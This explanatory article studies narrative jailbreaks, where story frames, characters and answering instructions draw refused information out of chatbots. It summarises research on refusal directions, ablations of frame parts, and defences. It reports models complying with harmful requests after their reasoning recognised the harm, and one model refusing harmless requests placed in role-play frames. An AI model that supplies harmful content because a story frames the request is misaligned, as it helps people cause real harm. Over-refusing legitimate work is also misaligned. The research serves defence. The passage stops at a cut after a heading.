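# Narrative jailbreaks: how stories and character roles draw harmful information from language models

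## What a narrative jailbreak is

A narrative jailbreak is an attempt to get information that a chatbot would refuse to give if asked directly, by requesting a story in which a character supplies it. For example, the user might ask for a scene in which an expert explains to another character how to do something forbidden. If the attempt works, the story includes that information in usable form. Otherwise, the chatbot refuses or writes a story that leaves the information out.

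### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. The units are actually tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the string and runs the function again until the reply is complete.

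Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a good deal of it fiction. In post-training, developers train it further to give good answers, for instance by using sample questions with ideal replies or a second model that grades its answers. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. A response that declines to supply what the user asked for is called a refusal.

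A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, by predicting likely words. Training makes refusals likely after certain kinds of request, but the model has no list of forbidden facts to check before it answers. Changing the text that comes before the answer can therefore make a different response likely. Some products add separate programs that read the conversation and block parts of it, but these don't change how the model itself generates text.

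The company that runs the chatbot writes part of the lead-up, called the system prompt. These text instructions go to the model with every message a user sends, and users normally don't see them. A company can use them to give the chatbot a name and a manner, describe what the business sells, and put some subjects off limits.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training or system prompt should have prevented. *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the problem to models' difficulty telling harmless requests from malicious ones. A malicious request framed as a story is harder to recognize because most requests for stories are harmless.

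### Character, scenario and answering instructions

A narrative jailbreak puts the request inside a story frame, which consists of a character, a scenario and instructions on how to answer. The character is someone who would plausibly have the information and be willing to share it. The scenario gives the character an occasion to talk. The instructions might tell the model to stay in the role or go into a certain amount of detail.

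Narrative jailbreaks combine a character, a scenario and instructions for answering in varying proportions. The early "DAN" attempts consisted almost entirely of character and answering instructions, while the "grandmother" ones relied on a sentimental scenario. Each element is ordinary and harmless by itself, as when people ask chatbots to play pirates, set scenes in submarines or write longer paragraphs. The combination becomes a jailbreak when it contains a request for something the model would decline if the user asked plainly.

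Other jailbreaks look quite different. In a cipher attack, the user encodes the harmful request so that its wording no longer resembles the requests the model learned to decline, and relies on the model to decode it. In another method, a program searches for a string of characters, often random-looking, that makes a refusal less likely when the user pastes it after the request. A fairly simple filter can look for signs of either attack, since few customers write in cipher or end their questions with nonsense. A narrative jailbreak is written in plain, grammatical language and looks like something a novelist might type, and anybody who can write a paragraph can attempt one.

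Narrative jailbreaks can overlap with other kinds of attack. GAO lists role-playing separately from gradual steering, where the attacker approaches the harmful content in small, innocent-looking steps, and from automated attacks, where two or more AI systems reword a request until a version gets through. But a story can unfold gradually over many messages, and a program can write it. GAO says that developers have programmed systems to stop the DAN attack, but that role-playing can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques.

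### The baker and the apprentice

Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website. The system prompt contains the recipe for the house rye so that the bot can answer allergen questions. It also contains an instruction never to reveal the recipe. A customer asks for the recipe and the bot declines. The customer then asks for a short story in which an old baker teaches his apprentice to make the house rye.

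The bot could write that story in at least two ways. In one, the baker takes the scales away and makes the boy push his hands into the dough until he can feel when it has enough water. The baker grumbles about his own teacher, who never wrote anything down either. The first loaf comes out like a brick. The second is better, and the old man eats a slice standing up and goes home.

In the other version the same two people stand at the same bench, and the baker tells the boy to take 600 grams of rye flour, 480 of water, 150 of sour starter and 12 of salt. The dough needs four hours at 26 degrees. The oven starts at 240 and comes down to 210 after a quarter of an hour. (Assume that these are the bakery's real figures.)

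In both stories, someone teaches another person to bake, but only the second includes the instructions. A rival bakery would pay for the second story and have no use for the first, however well written it was.

A simple test for telling them apart is whether a stranger could bake the house rye from the passage alone, with the surrounding story, names and speech marks removed. If so, the story has supplied the recipe. The fictional setting doesn't change this, because the recipe works the same way whoever reads it out.

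The bot didn't refuse in either version, so "the model didn't refuse" is a poor description of a successful jailbreak. The narrower term is harmful compliance, a response that supplies the harmful content, and only the second story has the bread equivalent of it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition for real safety tests. Its automatic judge counts a response as harmful if it accepts the request's premise uncritically, follows the instruction and gives actionable details that could help somebody do harm.

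One limitation of the test is that it applies to the answer, and a customer who only wanted a nice scene might type the same request as one who wanted the quantities, so either of the two stories above could result. We can tell these customers apart by their requests only when the instructions for the answer call for details that a scene doesn't need, such as exact weights.

Stories also vary in how much detail they reveal. A story that mentions resting dough overnight in a cold cellar reveals part of a bread recipe, but not all of it. Five such stories might reveal most of the recipe, so judging each passage separately can miss how much the whole conversation reveals.

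A response that looks like a leak may also be inaccurate. If the recipe had never been in the system prompt, the bot could still have written the second version with made-up weights and temperatures. It would look exactly like a leak but produce a bad loaf. Someone reading the transcript can't always tell whether the details are correct, and when the subject is dangerous, they can't check by trying the instructions.

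Finally, the test applies only to usable information. Some text does harm without instructing anyone, such as a degrading story about a real, named person. Lifting a paragraph out of that story to see whether it "works" would not detect the harm, so rules against such content need other grounds. The test fits narrative jailbreaks well because the term, as used here, means attempts to extract something usable.

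### Declared fiction and false pretext

The customer who asked for the story about the old baker was using declared fiction, a premise that the user openly presents as made up. The customer didn't lie, and both sides of the conversation had good reason to treat the baker as invented.

A different customer might falsely claim to be the bakery's new production manager and say she needs the recipe for a food-safety inspection in the morning. This is a false pretext, an invented premise that the user presents as true. Common forms include claiming a profession and claiming that the exchange is an authorised test.

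Declared fiction and claims about who the user is appear side by side in accounts of jailbreaks, but they call for different judgements. In the story about the old baker, it doesn't matter whether the premise is true. No fact about the baker could make it acceptable to print the recipe, so the bot only has to judge what the finished text would supply. The truth of the production manager's claim might matter a great deal, because if she really held the job, giving her the recipe could be right. The bot can't verify her job, so it has to weigh how likely the claim is, how bad disclosure would be if the claim were false, and whether real managers would use a public chat window to get recipes.

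A model that is misled by a false pretext may have responded sensibly to the information it had, but this doesn't excuse a model that prints the real recipe inside an openly invented story. The two failures also need different remedies. A staff login would stop someone from posing as the production manager, but it wouldn't stop someone from getting the recipe through a story.

Many cases mix fiction with claims about the real world. For example, a user may say that he is a novelist and needs the baking scene to be authentic. The scene is declared fiction, but his claim about himself may be false, and the model can respond to each separately. Even if he is a novelist, his readers won't be baking from the scene, so it can convince them without a working recipe. Some real novelists do want every gram correct, and they lose something if the model withholds the recipe. That loss would probably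 be a reason to share a rye bread recipe if it weren't secret, but it wouldn't justify sharing instructions for making a nerve agent.

True context can also loosen refusals, without any story or lie. Guo and colleagues gave chatbots a memory of innocent earlier conversations about topics such as hobbies, routines and work, then asked each model the same harmful questions with and without that memory. For GPT-4o, the share of questions that the judge counted as harmfully answered rose from 14.5% without memory to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory software. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 9% to as much as 30.9%. In one illustration, the memory of a user's hiking trips led the chatbot to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

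The models in that study are no longer the newest, and an automatic judge did the scoring, although the researchers found that it agreed closely with human raters. Still, the result points to a limit on what checking people's claims could achieve. A perfect lie detector would stop the fake production manager but would not affect the openly invented baker or the genuine hiker.

### Why developers don't simply forbid role-play

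A developer could respond to narrative jailbreaks by training a model to decline stories. This might be a good idea for the bakery's chatbot, which is there to sell bread, because hardly anyone would miss the fiction. More people would miss it in a general-purpose chatbot.

The amount of use a ban would cut off depends heavily on the platform. The share is small on the consumer version of ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. They classified 0.4% of messages as games and role-play, and about another 1.4% as fiction writing. Even so, 0.4% of the 18 billion weekly messages they report for July 2025 is roughly 70 million. Their sample also excludes users who gave their age as under 18, and role-play seems to be more common among younger users.

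Usage of Claude looks similar. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), its developer Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up 0.5% of conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, but Claude's training actively discourages it, so the figure reflects what the product allows as well as what people want.

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that role-play made up about 52% of the text going through open models there (models whose weights anyone can download). That figure needs careful reading because the study counts tokens, so one long adventure outweighs many quick questions. The role-play category also includes adult content, and an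 automatic classifier assigned the labels after reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample. The researchers suggest that people use open models for role-play partly because those models have fewer content filters. If they are right, a strict ban on role-play at one company would send some of its users to a less guarded model.

WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, gives the fullest view of what people write to chatbots. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified its 573,453 English conversations in *AI Fiction in the Wild* and found that 34% asked for fiction of some kind, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share asking for fiction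 fell to 7.1%. The service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits.

Role-play and fiction appear to make up a couple of percent of messages on the big assistants and far more on some other services, so no single percentage covers chatbots in general. On Character.AI, talking to characters is the entire product. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 3% of US adults use it, and 7% of those under 30. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how young users create characters there by writing system prompts that work as creative briefs, with a backstory and a world. The bakery does a simpler version of this when it gives its bot a name and a cheerful manner, so a rule against playing any character would prohibit that too.

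Many of the uses are hard to object to. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Character.AI users describe getting past writer's block, trying out other endings for stories they know, and putting a troubled television character through therapy. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of US adults by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, asked about personal uses, including role-play to rehearse situations people might face.

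The WildChat figures suggest that blocking only the fiction that sounds alarming would be poorly targeted. Standard moderation tools had flagged something as toxic in 35% of the fiction conversations that Gupta and colleagues identified, compared with about 7% of all other conversations. Fiction often contains threats, cruelty and sex, so a filter for alarming language would flag it frequently. The filter could still let the second baker through, because a list of weights and temperatures doesn't sound alarming.

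## Why a story can turn a refusal into an answer

A model that refuses a plain request will sometimes answer the same request inside a story, even when its wording is unchanged. Research on why this happens grew out of two hypotheses about jailbreaks in general, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Two hypotheses from 2023

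Developers train a chatbot to produce likely text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These goals usually fit together, but a prompt can make them compete. Suppose a customer asks the bakery's chatbot for a scene in which the old baker tells his apprentice the exact quantities. If the scene opens with the baker reaching for the scales, weights are likely to come next. Including them would also follow the customer's instruction, but it would break the rule about the secret recipe. What the chatbot writes depends on how strongly its training instilled each tendency.

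Wei and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests. They compared some attacks with slightly altered versions. One attack told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The researchers reasoned that training penalises a model for refusing such harmless-looking instructions, and that a refusal rarely follows an agreeable opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests under this attack, but only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Another attack told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests under those rules and none when the researchers reversed them.

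They attribute the effect of the early DAN role-play prompts to the same conflict. The instructions push the model towards the role, and once a reply begins in the character's voice, it is unlikely to continue with an apology from the assistant.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training never touched. When Wei and colleagues tried a cipher attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, while GPT-4 could read them and answered 34%. The more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack because it had learned to read the code without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it.

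A narrative jailbreak uses plain language, so competing objectives seems to explain it better than mismatched generalisation does. Mismatched generalisation might still contribute if safety training consisted mainly of direct questions, with few scripts or scenes. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the companies keep their training data private. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly for the same reason.

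They tested four popular role-play prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks, and success rates on GPT-4 ranged from 0% to 75%. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality, which is a looser standard than harmful compliance. On Claude v1.3 they report 0% for all four, although their results table lists one at 9%. They saw evidence that Anthropic had specifically trained that model to refuse harmful role-play. The training seems to have been rather indiscriminate, since Claude also refused a harmless control question placed in the same frames. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude.

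Wei and colleagues didn't expect larger models to solve the problem, because a larger model trained towards the same goals has the same conflict between them. GPT-4's training method, for instance, rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from its pre-trained version, which creates some trade-off between safety and ordinary text prediction.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents these hypotheses as the prominent account, but describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. This is partly because "competing objectives" describes pressures during training, not what happens when a trained model processes a particular prompt. A story might disguise the request so well that the model treats it as harmless, or the model might recognize the harm and answer anyway. The first failure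 would call for better recognition of harm, and the second for a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

### Harm recognition and refusal inside the model

Researchers can try to tell these apart by looking inside open models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers can average the hidden states for many harmful requests, then subtract the average for many harmless ones. The result is another list of numbers, called a direction, which points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. They can then add the direction to a model's hidden states while it runs, which is called steering, or remove it, and see what changes.

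In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction of this kind that controlled refusal. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), removing the refusal direction made models answer harmful requests without making them worse at other tasks, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Later researchers found that models have several independent refusal directions.

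Zhao and colleagues argued that the refusal direction is separate from the model's representation of harm. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and compared two places in the prompt. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second came a few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the request and the start of the reply.

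When the researchers removed these formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 to 17 points. Much of the refusal seems to form only when the model reaches the start of its answer.

The hidden states are consistent with this. Those at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. Those at the start of the answer grouped by whether the model would refuse. A harmless question that the model wrongly refused grouped with harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second.

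Grouping alone can't show what a direction does, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After a request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The model should answer "No" for a harmless request, but steering it along the harmfulness direction made it begin to answer "Certainly", as though the request were dangerous. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This makes sense if the refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal such as "No", whatever they mean in context.

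They then examined three kinds of jailbreak and found that some successful attacks had weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. They built a detector that flags a prompt when the harm signal at the end of the request is above zero, so the share of successful jailbreaks it catches roughly indicates how often that signal survived. One kind inserts a harmful request into a ready-made template, which is the closest of the three to a story frame. The detector caught 100% of these on both Llama models but 53.5% on Qwen2. It caught between 41.6% and 75% of the requests reworded to be persuasive. Persuasive wording seems to make the model classify some harmful requests as harmless, and templates may do the same on Qwen2.

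So both kinds of failure occur. But Zhao and colleagues used finished jailbreaks, which can't show what part of a frame makes a model answer.

### Taking the frame apart

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, built frames from separable parts and tested them on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections for testing safety training, and wrote a benign counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. In the bakery example, a request to write out the secret rye recipe might be paired with a request to write out a recipe the bakery has already published.

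This pairing is important because a frame adds vocabulary, length and a different tone, all of which change a model's hidden states. If a harmful request and its benign partner share the same frame, most of those changes affect both, so the remaining difference between them has more to do with harm.

The researchers wrote four frames and put every request in each one. Across the models and the two collections, average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for plain requests and from 0% to 10.4% for framed ones. Qwen3 changed the most, refusing 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests and none of them in any frame. The frames also reduced over-refusal. Gemma refused 18.1% of the benign AdvBench counterparts without a frame and less than 1% of them in each frame. This suggests that the frames made refusal less likely for harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

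In a separate experiment, the researchers divided each frame into its persona, scenario and instructions for answering, then tested all eight combinations. They kept the request and the wording of the remaining parts the same. A language model classified each reply as a refusal, harmful compliance or something else, such as a safe discussion or an answer with too little detail to be useful. The table gives average results for three of the models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

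| Parts of the frame present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
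| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each part had a fairly small effect on its own. The scenario alone raised harmful compliance by 5.4 points, and the instructions alone raised it by 12.5. Together they raised it by 51.9 points, far more than the 17.9 expected if their effects simply added up. The other two pairs also had much larger effects than the sum of their parts' separate effects.

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona when both were already present raised it by another 12.4. In the three-model results, a persona had a larger effect when only a scenario was present, raising compliance by 31.2 points. A persona adds less once a frame has both a scenario and instructions because most of the refusals are already gone.

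Models refused prompts that combined a persona with a scenario about as often as prompts that combined a scenario with instructions, but the prompts with instructions produced about 15 points more harmful compliance. The prompts with a persona more often led to replies that neither refused nor gave substantial help.

The main uncertainty is how accurately the judge labeled the replies. It marked 9,302 of 58,496 as uncertain, and the researchers had no independent human labels to check it against. They recalculated the effects assuming every uncertain or "other" label was wrong in the least favorable way. The effects of the scenario and the instructions would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9 points but remain positive. The persona's extra contribution could be anywhere from a 26.5-point decrease to a 46.3-point increase. Errors are unlikely to line up so perfectly, but the persona estimate is the least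 certain of the three.

These results suggest that a rule against playing characters would be a poor defence. A persona alone barely changed the outcome, while a scenario with instructions for answering produced most of the effect without a persona.

### Where the harm signal weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues next looked for the harm signal inside the models. At a given place in the prompt, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests and subtracted the average for the benign counterparts. They call this difference r when the requests are plain and δ when they are inside a frame. Their measure of how much of the original difference survives in the frame is

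ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ‖r‖² is r multiplied by itself in the same way. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. For plain requests, the harmful average is (6, 4) and the benign average is (2, 1), so r = (4, 3) and ‖r‖² = 16 + 9 = 25. If the difference inside the frame is δ = (3.2, 2.4), then δ · r = 12.8 + 7.2 = 20 and ρ = 20/25 = 0.8, so most of the original signal remains. If δ is only (0.4, 0.3), then ρ = 2.5/25 = 0.1.

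The score can be low even if the difference hasn't shrunk. If δ = (−3, 4), it is as long as r, but δ · r = −12 + 12 = 0. The model still separates harmful from benign requests in this case, but along a different direction. A score near zero therefore means only that the signal is missing from its usual direction, and the hidden state might still contain recoverable information about harm.

The researchers calculated ρ over the tokens of the request and again over the formatting tokens that start the answer. They split the requests that each model had refused when asked plainly into those where the frame removed the refusal and those where the refusal held. Three models had requests in both groups. On AdvBench, in the later layers, the average scores were:

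| | At the request | Where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Frame removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal held | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

When a frame succeeded, the models still separated the harmful request from its benign counterpart at the request, much as before. By the start of the answer, most of that separation along the usual direction had disappeared. The researchers call this safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is the proposed link that carries the distinction from the request to the decision to refuse. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores.

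The fall came mostly from the difference getting shorter, although its direction also changed. In these three models on AdvBench, the difference shrank to 17% to 29% of its plain length where the answer begins, compared with 88% to 99% at the request.

The comparison in the table's first column is weaker evidence than it looks. These models process text from left to right, so instructions placed after a request can't affect the hidden states at the request, and some of the high scores there would have appeared however the frame worked. The second column avoids this problem because both groups' scores come from the same place in the prompt. In that column, the refusals that held had two to three times as much of the signal left as those that didn't.

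Some of the groups in that comparison were tiny, because the frames removed nearly every refusal. Under the military frame, for example, Qwen2.5 retained only two refusals on AdvBench. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the analysis using only frames with at least 20 retained refusals.

### Restoring refusal, and what it costs

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether a weak signal causes the model's failure to refuse or only accompanies it. They edited the hidden states at the start of the answer and left the prompt unchanged.

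In the repair experiment, the researchers added the missing part of the signal, r − δ, to the models' hidden states while the models processed harmful requests in frames. In the toy example with δ = (0.4, 0.3), this would mean adding (3.6, 2.7). They also varied the strength of the addition, and with the best settings, some models went back to refusing 100% of the requests. In the reverse experiment, they removed the signal from harmful requests without a frame, and up to 96.8% of the refusals disappeared.

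This is good evidence that the hidden states at that point affect refusal. The percentages are less informative, because the researchers used the same requests to build and test the edits, then picked the best layer and strength. The method also didn't work for every frame. On Qwen3, repair raised refusal by 99.2 points for one frame and by 0.2 for another.

In a further experiment, the researchers steered the models against individual parts of the frame and tested the effect on separate requests. For the scenario, they computed the average hidden state with the scenario and the average without it, then shifted the model from the first towards the second. When the frame contained a scenario and instructions but no persona, this reduced harmful compliance by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3.

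The same edit raised refusals of the harmless counterpart requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Used as a safety feature, it would make Gemma refuse most ordinary questions asked in that kind of frame. Even before the edit, though, the judge had marked 81.8% of Gemma's answers to harmless requests in one of the two frames tested as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Chowdhury and colleagues present steering as a way to study the mechanism and don't recommend it as a defence.

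The researchers also looked for the components responsible, but only in Llama. They replaced the output of three attention heads (small units that carry information between positions in the text) with what those heads produced without the scenario. This cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. The researchers suspected that these heads respond to whether the model is supposed to carry out an activity or analyse it, but that explanation didn't hold up when they varied the wording, so they don't know what the heads represent.

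### How far the result applies to fiction

The four main models, released in 2024 and 2025, are small by current standards, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. A limited test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama found a smaller effect. In one frame, harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the model still refused 64.8% of the requests. The harm signal weakened in the same place as in the smaller models. Letting Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much, as harmful compliance in the frames was still 91.1% on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench.

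The first comparison also has a flaw. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the framed requests didn't. The missing message might explain some of the fall in refusals. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its results don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern. The experiment with the eight combinations also kept the system message constant.

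The frames placed the request in an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a red-team exercise (an authorised attempt to find weaknesses) and a historical case analysis. These professional scenarios are closer to false pretext than to declared fiction, which is the largest gap in this evidence on narrative jailbreaks.

The findings may well carry over to fiction, since a story frame has the same three parts and the explanation doesn't depend on the scenario being plausible. But this is an inference, because Chowdhury and colleagues didn't compare a professional frame with an openly fictional one. We can't tell from their figures how much more or less effective a story would be.

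### Heroes, egoists and villains

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, took 80 fictional characters from an existing role-play dataset, 20 at each of four moral levels: heroes such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Han Solo, and villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited them, giving 400 cases, and had a model rewrite each task as a scene for the character. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. Its verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200.

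The results below are attack success rates for eight models. The first column is for the task without any character.

| Model | No character | Hero | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
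| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

Playing a hero made seven of the eight models safer than they were with no character, which suggests that a story doesn't weaken refusal simply by being a story. The sharpest change came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, where Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe answers rose by nearly 57 points. A character who would normally break rules for personal gain seems to be enough to weaken refusal, even if that character isn't evil.

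Qin and colleagues also tried giving the model a character without rewriting the task as a scene. For Qwen3-32B, playing a villain raised the rate from 57.9% to 89.9%, and adding the scene did not increase it further. By contrast, a persona alone added under 4 points in Chowdhury and colleagues' study. The two studies used different kinds of persona. Qin and colleagues' characters had opposite effects depending on their morals, so a neutral professional role may not push a model far in either direction. The tasks also differed. Qin and colleagues took theirs from a collection of persuasive requests, which helps explain why several models answered around half of them without a character.

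Qin and colleagues swapped the heroes' and villains' tasks on Qwen3-32B to check whether the villains' tasks were easier. The rate for heroes was still low with the villains' tasks (18%, against 27% with their own), and the rate for villains was 59% with either set. The character therefore made more difference than the choice of task. But 59% is far below the villain rate in the table and about the same as this model's rate with no character, so the check is better evidence that heroes lower the rate than that villains raise it.

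### Reasoning that acknowledges the danger

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning was visible for four of the eight. Qin and colleagues could therefore look for cases of what they call "knowing but doing", in which the reasoning identified a request as harmful and the model then complied.

Qin and colleagues used the theory of moral disengagement to classify what they found. The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the theory to explain how people do harm while continuing to think well of themselves. He described eight ways people do this, such as claiming that the harm serves a higher purpose, giving it a gentler name, blaming an authority or the victim, and playing down the consequences. The researchers use the theory to sort patterns in text and don't claim that a model has a conscience.

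The researchers had to adapt some of Bandura's categories. His "moral justification" is an appeal to a worthy cause, but in the study it means reasoning that the model has to comply to stay faithful to its character. "Role justification" might have been a better name, since being true to Voldemort's personality is an odd moral cause. "Disregard of consequences" became the argument that no real harm can result because the situation is fictional.

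In the villain cases, the judge found role-based justification in 89.9% of DeepSeek-v3.2's reasoning, 92.0% of Qwen3-32B's and 93.9% of Qwen3-8B's. It found the argument that it was only fiction in 3.1% to 8.1%. If the written reasoning is any guide, these models usually supplied the information because it suited the character, and seldom because the story made it seem harmless.

This fits the competing objectives explanation quite well, because the instruction to stay true to the character appears in the reasoning as a reason against following the safety rule. The models rarely argued that information from a story wouldn't work in the real world, so reminding them that it does, a remedy people might try first, would rarely address their reasoning.

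Qin and colleagues write that 92% of successful villain jailbreaks contained this justification after the model had identified the harm. That figure matches the average of the three models above but leaves out the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, which had 17.2%. The average for all four is 73.2%. The percentages also appear to cover all villain cases, including failed attacks.

The models also didn't always identify the harm. The judge found that DeepSeek recognized the risk in 63.6% of its villain cases, Qwen3-32B in 66.0% and Qwen3-8B in 54.1%. In the remaining cases, between a third and almost half for each model, the reasoning contained no sign that the request was dangerous, so "knowing but doing" can't describe them. The persuasive wording of the tasks may be partly responsible. Zhao and colleagues' persuasion jailbreaks came from the same earlier research as these tasks, and lowered the harm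 signal more often than the other attacks did.

GPT-OSS-20B is an exception. Its reasoning mentioned the risk in 92.9% of villain cases, the highest rate of any model, and the attack succeeded in only 4%. It also scored very low for role fidelity, so it seems to have mostly dropped the character and refused.

Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produces an answer, because a model might settle on complying and then write a justification to fit. To address this, the researchers had a judge predict from the reasoning alone whether the model would comply, and it was right 93.5% of the time. This shows that the reasoning and the answer go together, but not that one causes the other, since reasoning that merely stated the outcome would predict it just as well. Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote no visible reasoning, had a similar jump between the flawed heroes and the egoists, so the written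 justification can't be necessary for the effect.

The two 2026 studies complement each other. Chowdhury and colleagues could show causation because they edited hidden states, but their study had no fictional characters. Qin and colleagues included such characters, but their only evidence was the models' own text. Both found many cases in which a model complied even though some sign of the harm was still present.

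### Training a model to reject the excuse

Qin and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a defence called MD-Shield. They collected cases in which a model had complied with a harmful request, and had GPT-4 rewrite them as examples of what the model should have done. In each rewritten example, the model reasons that the character would want to comply, checks whether the request could cause real harm, and rejects staying in character as a justification for complying. It then refuses in the character's voice. For example, a thief might decline because the job is beneath her professional standards. The model is still supposed to answer requests that are dangerous only within the fiction, such as one for a magic spell.

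The final set had just 180 of these examples, with some harmless role-play mixed in to preserve the model's ability to hold a normal conversation. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on it, the attack success rate on new cases from their own benchmark fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, while role fidelity rose from 0.95 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. With characters that weren't in the training data, the attack success rate fell from 7.8% to 4.4%. It also fell on outside tests, including from 14.2% to 4.8% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice.

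Prompting the model to think about safety at the start of its reasoning was much less effective. On the same new cases, attacks succeeded 33.0% of the time, more often than with no defence. The competing method RealSafe-R1, which uses 15,000 examples of general safety reasoning, beat MD-Shield on most of the tests, with an attack success rate of 5.0% on the new cases. However, RealSafe-R1 was worse at staying in character, with a fidelity score of 0.70 on one set of role-play attacks, compared with 0.91 for MD-Shield.

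All of these tests used single prompts, so they don't show whether the training would still work in a long conversation where a user gradually persuades the model to comply. The tests also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused every story with a villain could have done well on them. The comparison doesn't report how often MD-Shield refused harmless requests.

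## How a character displaces the assistant in a long conversation

Most of the experiments described so far put a whole story frame into one message, but people who role-play with chatbots usually write many messages and develop the character as they go. One account of how this affects refusals starts from the idea that the helpful assistant is itself a character the model plays.

### The assistant as a trained character

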